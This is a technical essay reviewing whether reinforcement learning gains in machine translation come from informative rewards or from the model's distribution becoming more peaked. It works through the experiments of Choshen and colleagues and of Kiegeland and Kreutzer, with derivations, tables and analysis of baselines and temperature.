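Choshen and colleagues give four reasons for believing that the reward was not responsible for the gains in their experiments:

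- The constant reward raised BLEU almost as much as the informative one.
- The model became more peaked, and earlier work on text generation had led them to expect better BLEU scores from a more peaked model.
- In their simulations, REINFORCE came close to the best solution only in the easiest cases, so they doubted that a real model could have learned much from its rewards.
- Subtracting a constant baseline, chosen so that the average reward was zero, stopped the model from learning.

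They found the failure with the baseline surprising, because REINFORCE usually learns faster when rewards are centred on zero, and did so in their simulations. But the peakiness effect depends on rewards being positive on average, because positive rewards make the model repeat whatever it samples. Removing the positive average removed the gain, as expected if peakiness caused it. This is arguably better evidence than the constant-reward run, since it suggests that the differences between rewards were not enough to improve the model on their own in this setup.

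Another possible reason for the failure is that a single constant baseline takes no account of how hard each sentence is. Suppose the baseline is 0.4. If the translations of an easy sentence all score around 0.8, the update makes even the worst of them more likely. If the translations of a hard sentence all score around 0.1, the update makes even the best of them less likely. With one sample at a time, these effects could easily outweigh the smaller differences between good and bad translations of the same sentence. A baseline that estimates the reward for each sentence would avoid much of this problem.

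The result with the constant baseline applies to one configuration, and Choshen and colleagues mention it in a single sentence without a BLEU score. Models still learned with other baselines in the experiments of Wu, Tian and colleagues and in MRT, which has a kind of baseline built in. Kiegeland and Kreutzer later criticised Choshen and colleagues for leaving out the usual baseline, a running average of past rewards.

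### Temperature and text-generating adversarial networks

The expectation that a more peaked model would score better came from *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018). In a generative adversarial network (GAN) for text, one network generates text while another learns to distinguish it from text written by people. Most of these GANs train the first network with REINFORCE, using the second network's output as the reward.

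Researchers had reported that GANs generated better sentences than models with ordinary supervised training. Caccia and colleagues showed that a supervised model could beat the GANs if its temperature was lowered. In one experiment, a fixed network with random parameters generated the training data, and the score measured how improbable each model's output was under that network, so lower was better. The supervised model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, worse than four published GANs, which scored between 6.91 and 8.74. At a temperature of 0.4 it scored 5.50, and at 0.001 it scored 4.58.

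By then the model was producing the same sequence over and over, and the score didn't measure variety. Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models on both quality and variety over a range of temperatures, and the supervised models still did better than the GANs trained with reinforcement learning. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same procedure and also found that lower temperatures gave better but less varied text.

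Caccia and colleagues also saw the entropy of a GAN's generator drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. GANs may therefore have looked better partly because training had in effect lowered the temperature. Caccia and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether training had also taught the GANs anything useful. As in translation, reinforcement learning reduced entropy, a score improved, and researchers credited the reward.

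But the two tasks differ in ways that weaken the parallel. The GANs generated sentences from nothing, drawing each token at random. If a model has a 2% chance of drawing a badly wrong token at each position, about a third of its 20-token sentences will contain one. Halving that chance reduces the share to 18%. A lower temperature helps by making these errors rarer. A translation system normally uses beam search, which does not draw tokens at random, so it avoids most of these errors at any temperature.

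BLEU also measured something different for the GANs. It counted how many short word sequences in an output appeared anywhere in a large collection of real text, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence. On news text, with sequences of up to five words, a supervised model at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32, while real news sentences scored 0.23. In translation, BLEU compares each output with the reference for its own source sentence, which stock phrases will not match.

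Sharpening can still change the output of beam search, though not always for the better. In the earlier example, beam search preferred a path with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 to the greedy path, with 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the greedy path's first word also has seven other continuations with a probability of 0.1 each, and the other path's first word has one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then raises the greedy path's probability from 0.18 to 0.39 and lowers the other path's from 0.36 to 0.30, so beam search switches to the greedy path.

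As the temperature approaches zero, beam search always ends up choosing the greedy translation, which usually scores one or two BLEU points lower than ordinary beam search. Strong, uniform sharpening should therefore lower BLEU. Mild sharpening might help. Choshen and colleagues don't report testing this, though it takes little compute to lower the pretrained model's temperature slightly and translate the test set again.

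Reinforcement learning sharpens the distribution more at some positions than at others, and it can change which token is most probable. Choshen and colleagues found that the reference token was the model's first choice somewhat more often after training, with either reward. That would raise BLEU, but changing the temperature cannot produce it, because temperature does not affect how the tokens are ranked. Greater certainty alone therefore does not explain why training the model on its own samples with a constant reward moved it towards the reference.

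### How much the result can support

Choshen and colleagues state their conclusion with varying strength. After reporting the scores, they write only that an improvement in BLEU "may partially result from reward-independent factors", with peakiness as an example. In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, they drop "partially" and name changes in the shape of the distribution. In the discussion, they go further and attribute the improvements in their own experiments to artefacts such as peakiness, not to the reward.

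For the field as a whole, they offer two explanations and think one of them is probably right. The gains may have nothing to do with the information in the reward, or reinforcement learning may be reordering the few tokens that the pretrained model already ranked highest. In the second case the reward would contribute to the gains, although they think reranking the model's outputs might achieve the same thing more easily.

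The cautious version fits the evidence best. A gain of 0.4 BLEU is hard to detect on one test set. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of one BLEU point. Under the same assumptions, the chance of detecting 0.42 points with 3,000 sentences, roughly the size of the 2014 news test, is about 27%. That figure is probably too low here, because they based their estimate on quite different systems, whereas a model gives many of the same translations before and after fine-tuning. The repeated trials also make it unlikely that the gain was due to chance.

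Choshen and colleagues give no error bars for the scores of 30.73 and 30.72, so the effects of the two rewards may differ more than these scores suggest. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, as they did for Edunov and colleagues, then the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14. Either the BLEU reward or the constant reward could then be better by almost 0.3 points, about two-thirds of the whole gain, and the two runs could still score the same by chance.

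A gain of this size is also weak evidence that the translations improved. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared BLEU with human judgements for thousands of pairs of systems. When two systems differed by 0.27 BLEU points, BLEU agreed with people about which was better no more often than chance, and at 0.52 points it agreed 55% of the time. BLEU was more reliable when one system was an improved version of the other, as here, but Choshen and colleagues report no human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that testing a system on the metric used to train it can inflate its score. That should have favoured the system trained with the BLEU reward, but the one trained with a constant reward matched it.

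The experiment covers one language pair and one kind of text, on which the model had already trained. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this may be why the constant reward did so well, because an informative reward can gain only a few tenths of a point in this setting and an uninformative one needs only a small gain to match it.

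## Why rewarding every output equally makes a model more certain

When every output earns the same reward, changing the model's probabilities doesn't change the expected reward, so the average REINFORCE update is zero. But when Choshen and colleagues simulated single updates with a constant reward, the distributions became more peaked. This can happen because individual updates are not zero, and updates that cancel on average can still lower entropy on average.

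### The average update

With a reward of 1 and no baseline, each update follows the gradient of $\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for whichever translation $y$ the model has sampled. Averaging over all the translations it could have sampled gives

$$\sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

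The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are.

At a single position, the updates cancel on average. With a step size of 1, each update raises the sampled token's score (the number that enters the softmax) by one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score by that token's own probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 therefore gains 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 the other nine times, so its average change is zero.

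With a reward of 1, each update is a step of supervised training on a translation the model has just sampled, instead of on the human translation. The supervised loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of its training data. Here the training data are drawn from the model's current probabilities, so the two already match, and on average the model has nothing to learn from its samples.

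This also weakens one alternative explanation for the gains, that training on its own output teaches a model to recover from its mistakes. After a mistake, the training target is just the model's own sampled continuation.

The equivalence holds only if outputs are sampled at random from the model's probabilities during training. Self-training, a common technique in machine translation, often uses the model's best translation as the target instead. The most probable token is then the target nearly every time, so its score keeps rising instead of the updates canceling out.

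### An example with three tokens

Suppose that after "the committee will" the model gives "vote" a probability of 0.6, "decide" 0.3 and "meet" 0.1. The reward and the step size are both 1. The table lists the three possible updates, with each set of numbers in the order "vote", "decide", "meet". Entropy is in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits.

| Token sampled | Chance | Change in scores | New probabilities | Largest probability | Entropy |
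|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vote" | 0.6 | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.741, 0.184, 0.075 | 0.741 | 0.728 |
| "decide" | 0.3 | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 | 0.322, 0.590, 0.088 | 0.590 | 0.891 |
| "meet" | 0.1 | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 | 0.413, 0.279, 0.308 | 0.413 | 1.084 |
| Average after the update | | 0, 0, 0 | 0.582, 0.315, 0.102 | 0.663 | 0.812 |
| Before the update | | | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.898 |

The changes in the scores average exactly zero, but average entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.812. Entropy is a curved function of the scores, and here it mostly curves downwards, like the top of a hill, so score changes that cancel out still lower entropy on average.

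The average largest probability rises from 0.600 to 0.663, while the average probability of "vote", initially the most probable token, falls slightly to 0.582. The largest probability rises because it sometimes belongs to "decide" after the update. Each update raises the probability of the token the model has just sampled. In 60% of cases that token is "vote", which gains only 0.141, but "vote" loses 0.278 when the model samples "decide" and 0.187 when it samples "meet". Choshen and colleagues describe the peakiness effect as the initially most probable tokens gaining probability, which in this example is true of most updates but not of the average.

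Entropy doesn't fall from every starting point. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derived the average change in entropy when rewards are random, and worked out the case of two tokens with probabilities $\beta$ and $1 - \beta$. Their update rule differs somewhat from REINFORCE, but the same calculation for REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 and a small step size $\eta$ gives a change with the same sign:

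$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -2\eta^2 \beta^2 (1-\beta)^2 \left[1 + (1 - 2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right]$$

The bracket is positive only if both probabilities lie between 0.176 and 0.824. Outside that range, entropy rises on average. If the model starts at 0.9 and 0.1, a full step of size 1 leaves average entropy almost unchanged at about 0.325. The average largest probability falls from 0.900 to 0.885, because the more likely token gains a little probability nine times out of ten and loses a lot the tenth time. A translation model is often this certain of its next token, so a constant reward should sharpen the distribution at some positions and slightly flatten it at others.

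### Step size, batch size and baseline

For small steps, the average fall in entropy is proportional to the square of the step size. In the three-token example it is 0.086 with a step size of 1, 0.021 with 0.5, and less than 0.001 with 0.1.

An informative reward can also change entropy, and its effect is proportional to the step size itself. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect depends on how closely rewards follow the model's log-probabilities. If tokens that are already more probable also earn higher rewards, entropy falls. A constant reward doesn't vary with log-probability, so only the effect of noise remains. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should therefore halve the sharpening from noise but leave the sharpening from an informative reward about the same.

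Averaging an update over several samples makes it less noisy. With $N$ samples from the same position, the fall in entropy shrinks by a factor of about $N$, and the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for random rewards contains nearly the same factor. A translation batch mostly contains different sentences, so a given position may come up only once, and its contribution is much smaller if the update averages over the batch. But Adam, which Choshen and colleagues used, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent updates, so a run whose updates are pure noise can still take steps of ordinary length.

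Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the number that multiplies the update. With a constant reward of 1, a baseline of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the step size, and a baseline of 1 makes every update zero. A standard baseline is the running average of past rewards, which soon reaches 1 in such a run, so the model stops training.

BLEU rewards used without a baseline also contain a constant part. If the rewards average 0.5, each update is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the difference between the reward and 0.5, and is informative. The second is the update that a constant reward of 0.5 would have produced, and adds only noise.

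The effect of a baseline over many steps is harder to see from a single update. With a baseline of 2, every update in the three-token example lowers the sampled token's probability, yet average entropy after one step still falls, to 0.841. Over repeated steps, however, the model behaves differently depending on whether updates raise or lower that probability. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond variance reduction* that raising the probability of a sampled action makes the model likely to sample it again and raise it further, which they call committal behaviour, while lowering it makes the model try something else.

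They tested this on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using two baselines that make the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, the model quickly became almost certain of one action, sometimes the second-best. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action, though they could take longer to converge. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for improbable actions, and report similar behaviour for ordinary policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites this work as evidence that reducing commitment may matter more than reducing noise in what baselines do.

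Step size also affects how soon a model commits and to which action. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes, with two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. As the step size increased, the model settled sooner, and it settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials.

### When the samples are not drawn exactly

A constant reward has a much stronger effect if the model's samples come from a different distribution from the one being trained. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, or at a temperature below 1, but compute the update as if they had sampled from the full distribution. The average change in the scores is then no longer zero. It equals the step size times the reward times the difference between the sampling probabilities and the model's own.

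If the model in the three-token example never samples "meet", it draws "vote" two-thirds of the time and "decide" one-third. With a step size of 0.1, the average update now raises the score of "vote" by 0.0067 and "decide" by 0.0033, and lowers the score of "meet" by 0.01. Average entropy falls by about 0.0035, more than four times as much as with exact sampling.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that adding a positive constant to every reward lowers entropy, to first order, whenever sampling favours tokens that are already probable under the model. Sampling at a temperature above 1 makes the same constant raise entropy. They also measured the effect while training a language model with about two billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. When they sampled only from the model's most probable tokens, each unit added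 to the rewards lowered entropy by 0.107 nats per step. With exact sampling, the effect was 0.001, with a standard error of 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their runs used a small learning rate and 128 answers per step, so the noise effect should be tiny.

Early work on translation sometimes trained on outputs from beam search, which is an extreme case of this mismatch. Choshen and colleagues sampled token by token, and note that beam search would have strengthened the peakiness effect. They do not mention restricting sampling to likely tokens or changing the temperature, so any sharpening under their constant reward probably did not come from this mismatch.

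### The simulation on real output distributions

Choshen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a constant reward sharpens the distributions that a translation model actually produces. They built a minimal model with one adjustable score for each of the 30,715 tokens in the vocabulary, and took the starting scores from a pretrained Transformer as it translated a standard development set. They sampled 10,000 of these distributions and applied one REINFORCE update to each, with a reward of 1 for every token.

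Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The average probability of the most probable token rose, as did the average total probability of the ten most probable tokens. The histograms show that an update was far more likely to raise these probabilities than to lower them. As with "vote" in the example, though, frequent increases alone would not guarantee a higher average.

The size of the fall is uncertain because they give the first figure to only one decimal place. The true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.1. They also don't state the step size for this experiment. In their longer simulations they used 0.1, after finding that smaller values didn't improve reward. With that step size, the noise effect should be well under 0.01, and a fall of 0.05 from a single step would need a much larger step size.

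They considered one step enough because the average update is zero after every step, so any sharpening in the first would grow in the next. That doesn't follow for every position, since entropy tends to rise at first where the distribution is already very peaked. But many positions in translation are uncertain, and a model that repeatedly reinforces its own samples at one position will usually end up giving most of the probability to one token.

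In the simulation with 20 samples per update, minimum risk training (MRT) produced only a small peakiness effect, even when rewards differed between tokens. Choshen and colleagues attribute this to the way MRT compares samples with each other, which keeps tokens outside the sample from losing probability.

The simulation differs from real training in two ways. Real training seldom returns to the same position in the same sentence more than a handful of times, so the model has few chances to become more certain there. A real model also uses the same parameters at every position, so an update for one sentence affects others.

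### From sharper probabilities to a higher BLEU score

Lowering the temperature improves text that a model samples at random, but it cannot change a greedy translation. The decoder therefore determines whether uniform sharpening could explain any of the gain in BLEU.

Choshen and colleagues don't name their decoder, but they say they copied their remaining settings exactly from Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues decoded their Transformer using beam search with a beam of 4 and a length penalty of 0.6, which offsets some of beam search's preference for short outputs. The 2019 scores therefore probably come from beam search too, so uniform sharpening could have affected them.

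The likely direction of the effect follows from the definition of temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the log-probability of a whole translation becomes

$$\log P_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log P(y \mid x) - \sum_j \log Z_j, \qquad Z_j = \sum_v p_j(v)^{1/\tau}$$

where $p_j(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $j$. The first term keeps all translations in their original order. The second can reorder them. For a temperature slightly below 1, $-\log Z_j$ is approximately $(1/\tau - 1)$ times the entropy at position $j$, so a translation gets a small bonus for every uncertain position it passes through. At a temperature of 0.9, for example, a translation that was 10% less probable than a rival overtakes it if the entropies along its path add up to a little over one nat more.

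Since entropy is never negative, each extra word adds to the bonus, so mild sharpening should make beam search choose somewhat longer translations. Because BLEU penalises short outputs, this could raise the score without improving the choice of words. If the pretrained model's output was 97% as long as the references, increasing that to 98.3% with the same precisions would raise BLEU from 30.31 to 30.72, which is the entire gain from the constant reward. If the output was already long enough, the extra length would not raise the score. Choshen and colleagues do not report output lengths, so it isn't possible to tell which case applies, though the length penalty in beam search would already have corrected some of any shortfall.

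Kiegeland and Kreutzer found a case in which strong sharpening did not improve BLEU. They used a constant reward to train a model on a different kind of text from its pretraining data. The average probability of the most probable token rose by 0.52, while that of the reference token fell by 0.12. BLEU fell at the learning rate they used for their other runs. Self-training on the same text also sharpened the model greatly without improving BLEU. When a model is trained on its own samples for unfamiliar text, it often becomes more certain of wrong words. The result therefore fits the explanation of the sharpening, but it is evidence against the claim that sharpening is enough to raise BLEU. It is weaker evidence about familiar text, where more of the model's samples are right.

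### What shared parameters could change

The average update from a constant reward is zero regardless of how the parameters produce the probabilities, so this also holds for a Transformer, which shares parameters across contexts. Sharing does change the effect of the noise, because an update that raises the probability of "vote" after "the committee will" may also raise it after "the parliament will". Random updates from similar sentences partly cancel, as they would in a larger batch, which should make the model less likely to become certain of a word at a given position just because it happened to sample it.

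Noise can also change properties that affect every sentence, such as how sharp the probabilities are overall or how likely the model is to end a sentence early. These changes could raise or lower BLEU, and the stopping rule may have kept helpful changes more often than harmful ones.

Dropout may also have broken the exact cancellation. Choshen and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1, but don't say whether dropout was active when the model drew its samples. If the full network produced the samples but the update used a network with parts switched off, their probabilities would differ. The formula that Wang and colleagues use for other mismatches implies that the constant reward would then train the partial network to imitate the full one. This resembles distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and could plausibly improve translation without any information from the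 reward.

Some systematic influence of this kind, or the supervised updates that the 2019 runs may have included, would help explain why the constant reward moved the model towards the reference translations. If the model only became more certain of whichever outputs it happened to sample, it would not be expected to favour the references.

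## The case that informative rewards do matter

Choshen and colleagues tested the constant reward on the kind of text the model had already been trained on, where even a good reward could improve it little. Kiegeland and Kreutzer ran the comparison on both familiar text and a new kind of text. On the new text, rewarding translations by their BLEU scores added between 1.2 and 6.7 points, while rewarding them all equally added nothing, so most of that gain must have come from the reward. The experiments are less useful for explaining the 2019 result, because they did not recreate the conditions under which a constant reward had worked.

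### One task, two starting models

All the reinforcement learning and test data came from IWSLT14, a collection of about 159,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks. The two models differed only in their pretraining. One was pretrained on the same TED talks, so its reinforcement learning was in-domain. The other was pretrained on 3.9 million sentence pairs from WMT15, which contains web pages, news commentary and parliamentary debates, so its reinforcement learning was cross-domain.

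Both models were small six-layer Transformers. Kiegeland and Kreutzer sampled one translation for each German sentence, or five for minimum risk training (MRT), and ran every experiment three times. The table shows average BLEU with a beam of 5, and the relative change in the average probability of the mode. Policy gradient here means REINFORCE. The reward is the BLEU score of the sampled translation unless the row lists another.

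| Training after pretraining | In-domain BLEU | Change in mode | Cross-domain BLEU | Change in mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | | 20.35 | |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | +1% | 20.35 | +115% |
| Self-training | | | 20.35 | +99% |
| Policy gradient, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | +17% | 21.58 | +79% |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | +25% | 22.62 | +89% |
| Policy gradient, rescaled reward | 34.30 | +24% | 23.50 | +88% |
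| Policy gradient, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | +30% | 23.71 | +95% |
| Policy gradient, baseline | 34.40 | +28% | 24.53 | +95% |
| Policy gradient, baseline, temperature 1.05 | 34.51 | +28% | 24.53 | +94% |
| Policy gradient, baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | +30% | 25.02 | +95% |
| MRT | 34.68 | +33% | 27.08 | +104% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | | | 29.38 | +25% |

In-domain, none of the methods raised the score much. Plain policy gradient added 0.12 points, policy gradient with a baseline added 0.28, and MRT added 0.56. The 0.11-point gap between the BLEU reward and the constant reward is probably real, because repeated runs differed so little, but few readers would notice it. Cross-domain, the same three methods added 2.27, 4.18 and 6.73 points.

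The WMT15 model was weak, and weaker models tend to gain more from reinforcement learning, so these gains would probably be smaller with a stronger model. This does not affect the comparison between rewards, because the constant-reward run started from the same model.

### Information from new references

In the cross-domain runs, the model had never trained on the reference translations used to compute the BLEU scores, so every reward contained a little new information about how people translate TED talks. In the in-domain runs, the model had already learned word by word from all the references used in scoring.

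Kiegeland and Kreutzer point out that the model gained several points without ever seeing a reference translation, but the references were still the source of what it learned. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the references directly, added 9.03 points. Plain policy gradient achieved 25% of that improvement, policy gradient with a baseline 46%, and MRT 75%. Anyone who has the references would do better to use them for supervised training.

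The experiment was meant to simulate a situation where nobody has references but people can say how good a translation is. Kreutzer had already argued, in the blog post from Heidelberg University, that reinforcement learning belongs in settings like this, where expert translations cost too much, a system talks with its users, or it has to adapt to one customer's preferences. Kreutzer also warns in the post that human scores are inconsistent and that people will rate only a limited number of outputs, while BLEU always gives the same output the same score and a program can compute it for every sample. Training on human ratings would therefore probably produce smaller gains than these experiments did.

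### Practice on new text without a useful reward

Training on TED talks might have improved the cross-domain model whatever the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer checked this with two controls, the constant reward and self-training on the German sentences. Neither changed BLEU, which stayed at 19.74 with greedy decoding, 20.35 with a beam of 5 and 20.10 with a beam of 50, and the standard deviation over three runs was zero.

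The BLEU scores reported for the constant reward almost certainly belong to the pretrained model, because they are exactly the same in three separate runs and at three beam sizes. Under that reward, the average probability of the mode rose from about 0.45 to 0.97, and that of the reference token fell by 0.12. A model that had changed so much would not keep exactly the same score.

The likely cause is a stopping rule like the one in the 2019 study, which returns the pretrained model if no later version scores higher on the development set. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Joey NMT, the toolkit that Kiegeland and Kreutzer used, describes a stored best score that users can keep or discard when they adapt a model to new text. The development score also stayed at 18.86 with zero spread, which fits this explanation. The changes in probability must come from a later version, so the constant-reward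 row in the table combines measurements of two different models.

The preprint supports this reading. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report there that the constant reward lowered scores at the learning rate of 0.0001 that they used for the other cross-domain runs. Lowering the rate to 0.00001 prevented most of the damage but gained only 0.09 points on average, and self-training at the lower rate gained 0.1. In the conference version, they say only that neither control improved on the pretrained model, which is accurate but understates how badly the constant reward did.

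More tuning might have improved the two controls slightly, but it probably would not have closed the gap between 0.1 points and the 2.27 that plain policy gradient gained, let alone the 6.73 from MRT.

### Peakiness against BLEU

Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that gains in BLEU are not tied to peakiness. Their best example is the rescaled reward, which scored 0.88 BLEU points more than plain policy gradient cross-domain while raising the mode's probability slightly less. The BLEU difference is about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs of each.

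The table's evidence that peakiness raises the BLEU score depends on which rows are included. Across the eight cross-domain settings that used BLEU as the reward, the increase in the mode's probability and the BLEU score have a correlation of 0.95. Adding the constant-reward and self-training rows reduces the correlation to roughly zero, and it would probably be negative if the table gave those two models' true scores. Supervised fine-tuning had the highest score but increased the mode's probability by only 25%.

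The probability of the reference token is a much better guide. Kiegeland and Kreutzer give its average change for seven of the cross-domain settings:

| Cross-domain training | Change in probability of reference token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| MRT | +0.126 | 27.08 |
| Policy gradient, baseline | +0.103 | 24.53 |
| Policy gradient, temperature 0.8 | +0.102 | 23.71 |
| Policy gradient, rescaled reward | +0.098 | 23.50 |
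| Policy gradient | +0.095 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, temperature 1.2 | +0.082 | 21.58 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | −0.123 | 20.35 |

The settings rank in the same order in both columns. Training made the model's probabilities much more concentrated in all seven settings, and in the six with an informative reward it also raised the probability of the words a human translator had used.

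Greedy decoding gives further evidence that sharpening is not the whole explanation. Sharpening alone cannot change a greedy translation, yet cross-domain greedy scores rose from 19.74 to 22.34 with plain policy gradient and to 26.98 with MRT. In-domain greedy scores rose from 33.49 to 33.84 with policy gradient and to 34.52 with MRT, more than the scores with a beam of 5 did. Training must therefore have changed which words the model ranked first, mostly for the better.

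Kiegeland and Kreutzer instead attribute the larger greedy gains to exploration, arguing that a model that has explored many outputs during training needs less search afterwards. They also found that a beam of 50 hurt the trained models less than the pretrained one. In-domain, widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered the pretrained model's score by 0.24 points and the MRT model's by 0.05. They take this as a sign that training on their own outputs made the models more robust to their own mistakes. Sharper probabilities could explain at least part of this, though, since greedy decoding and beam search agree more often when one token dominates at each position.

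They also tried to vary peakiness directly by changing the temperature during training. In-domain, temperatures of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 led to quite different increases in the mode's probability, but BLEU varied by only 0.11 points. Cross-domain, the model became more peaked and scored higher at lower temperatures. The cross-domain result fits the peakiness explanation, so the temperature test does not refute it.

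Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the cross-domain pattern to exploration. In the preprint, they say that more cautious sampling helps because the model is less familiar with the new text. In the conference version, they say instead that the model has lower entropy on the new text. Their measurements favour the preprint's explanation, because they imply that the mode had an average probability of about 0.45 on the new text before training, compared with 0.66 in-domain. An uncertain model samples many poor translations, and training without a baseline still reinforces them. A lower temperature reduces their number.

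### Rewards below zero

Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute much of the difference between methods to negative rewards. Their running-average baseline produces negative rewards, as does their other method, which rescales the rewards in each batch so that the lowest becomes −0.5 and the highest 0.5.

Suppose a translation earns a reward of 0.15, recent rewards average 0.2, and the rewards in its batch range from 0.05 to 0.45. Plain policy gradient makes this poor translation more probable, in proportion to its reward. Subtracting the running average changes the reward to −0.05, and rescaling changes it to −0.25, so both methods make the translation less probable. In the cross-domain experiments, rescaling scored 0.88 points higher than plain policy gradient, and subtracting the running average scored 1.91 points higher.

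MRT scored 4.46 points more than plain policy gradient, but that difference has other causes too. MRT compares five translations of the same sentence, so the sentence's difficulty largely cancels out. It also receives five rewards per sentence instead of one, and because the two methods needed a similar number of steps to reach their best scores, MRT learned from far more rewards in total.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of a reward's sign from the effect of its content. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not try random rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, which would also have made some translations more likely and others less likely.

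### Why a baseline helped in 2021 and not in 2019

Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline stopped their model from learning. In the 2021 experiments, a baseline improved results on familiar text too, from 34.24 to 34.40, so the change of domain cannot explain why the two studies disagree.

Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant baseline that brought the average reward to zero, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average of the reward, which adjusts as the model improves. The difference should hardly matter on familiar text. A gain of 0.4 BLEU points raises the average reward by only about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a constant that was right at the start would still be nearly right at the end.

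A constant baseline also ignores how difficult each sentence is, but that alone probably doesn't explain the failure in 2019. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's model learned even though its baseline, a running average over all sentences, ignores difficulty too, and they likewise drew only one translation per sentence.

The size of the updates is a more promising explanation. Both groups used Adam, so subtracting a baseline does not make the steps much smaller. The subtraction removes the general push towards whatever the model samples and leaves the differences between rewards, which are noisy. If the steps are too large for such a noisy signal, the development score falls from the start and the stopping rule returns the pretrained model. Choshen and colleagues saw this outcome when they raised the learning rate tenfold. However, they had tuned the learning rate and the baseline on the development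 set, so a badly chosen step size is less likely. They do not describe the failed runs in enough detail to show whether step size was the cause.

Theoretical work supports the 2021 result. Chung and colleagues also tested the model's current average reward as a baseline in their three-action problem, and the model always ended at the best action, though sometimes slowly. They proved that, in one case, the baseline with the least noisy updates can leave a model stuck on a worse action, while a higher baseline with noisier updates is certain to lead it to the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that natural policy gradient finds the best solution if the baseline is the average reward in each state, even though the updates can remain extremely noisy. The baseline works there by making the updates less aggressive. Both results concern models that face the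 same choice many times, which seldom happens in translation.

The mode's probability rose slightly more with the baseline than without it, both in-domain and cross-domain, although this theory might lead one to expect a baseline to keep the model less peaked. This is probably because the model learned more about which words earn high scores. Like Wu, Tian and colleagues before them, Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a learned baseline brought no improvement.

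### Why the constant reward no longer helped on familiar text

Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that the constant reward did so well in 2019 because all gains are small on familiar text. But their own constant reward gained only 0.01 points on such text, compared with 0.41 in 2019. Something in the 2019 setup produced a gain that theirs did not, and the two setups shared little beyond the language pair and the basic method.

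| | Choshen and colleagues | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, in-domain | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | WMT15 | IWSLT14 | WMT15 |
| Reinforcement learning text | WMT15 | IWSLT14 | IWSLT14 |
| Width of the model | 512 | 256 | 128 |
| BLEU reward | For each token, averaged over 20 completions | For the whole translation | For the whole translation |
| Learning rate | 0.005, with warm-up and decay | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
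| Gain from BLEU reward, no baseline | +0.42 | +0.12 | +2.27 |
| Gain from constant reward | +0.41 | +0.01 | None |

The difference in the BLEU reward may help to explain why policy gradient gained more in 2019 than in the in-domain runs of 2021, but it can't explain the different results with a constant reward, which was the same in both studies. The most obvious possible explanation for those is the learning rate. For small steps, the sharpening from a constant reward grows with the square of the step size. The 2019 learning rate was 500 times the in-domain rate of 2021, though warm-up and decay make an exact comparison hard.

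At that low learning rate, the constant reward raised the mode's probability by only 1%, or by nearly 3% according to the absolute change that Kiegeland and Kreutzer also report. The model hardly sharpened and hardly improved, so this run cannot count against the peakiness explanation. A proper test would have needed a learning rate high enough for the constant reward to make the in-domain model about as peaked as the BLEU reward did. The cross-domain run did produce a very peaked model, but on text where many of its first choices were wrong.

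The in-domain figures weaken another part of the 2019 argument, the claim that likely tokens gain probability whatever the rewards are. At the same learning rate, the BLEU reward raised the mode's probability at least about ten times as much as the constant reward did. Most of the sharpening seems to have depended on differences between rewards, as one would expect if likely words also tend to earn higher scores. If so, the greater peakiness that Choshen and colleagues measured after training on BLEU is no reason to doubt that their model learned from the reward. However, the development score after the in-domain constant-reward runs was exactly the pretrained model's, so the small change under the constant reward may partly reflect a checkpoint saved very early in training.

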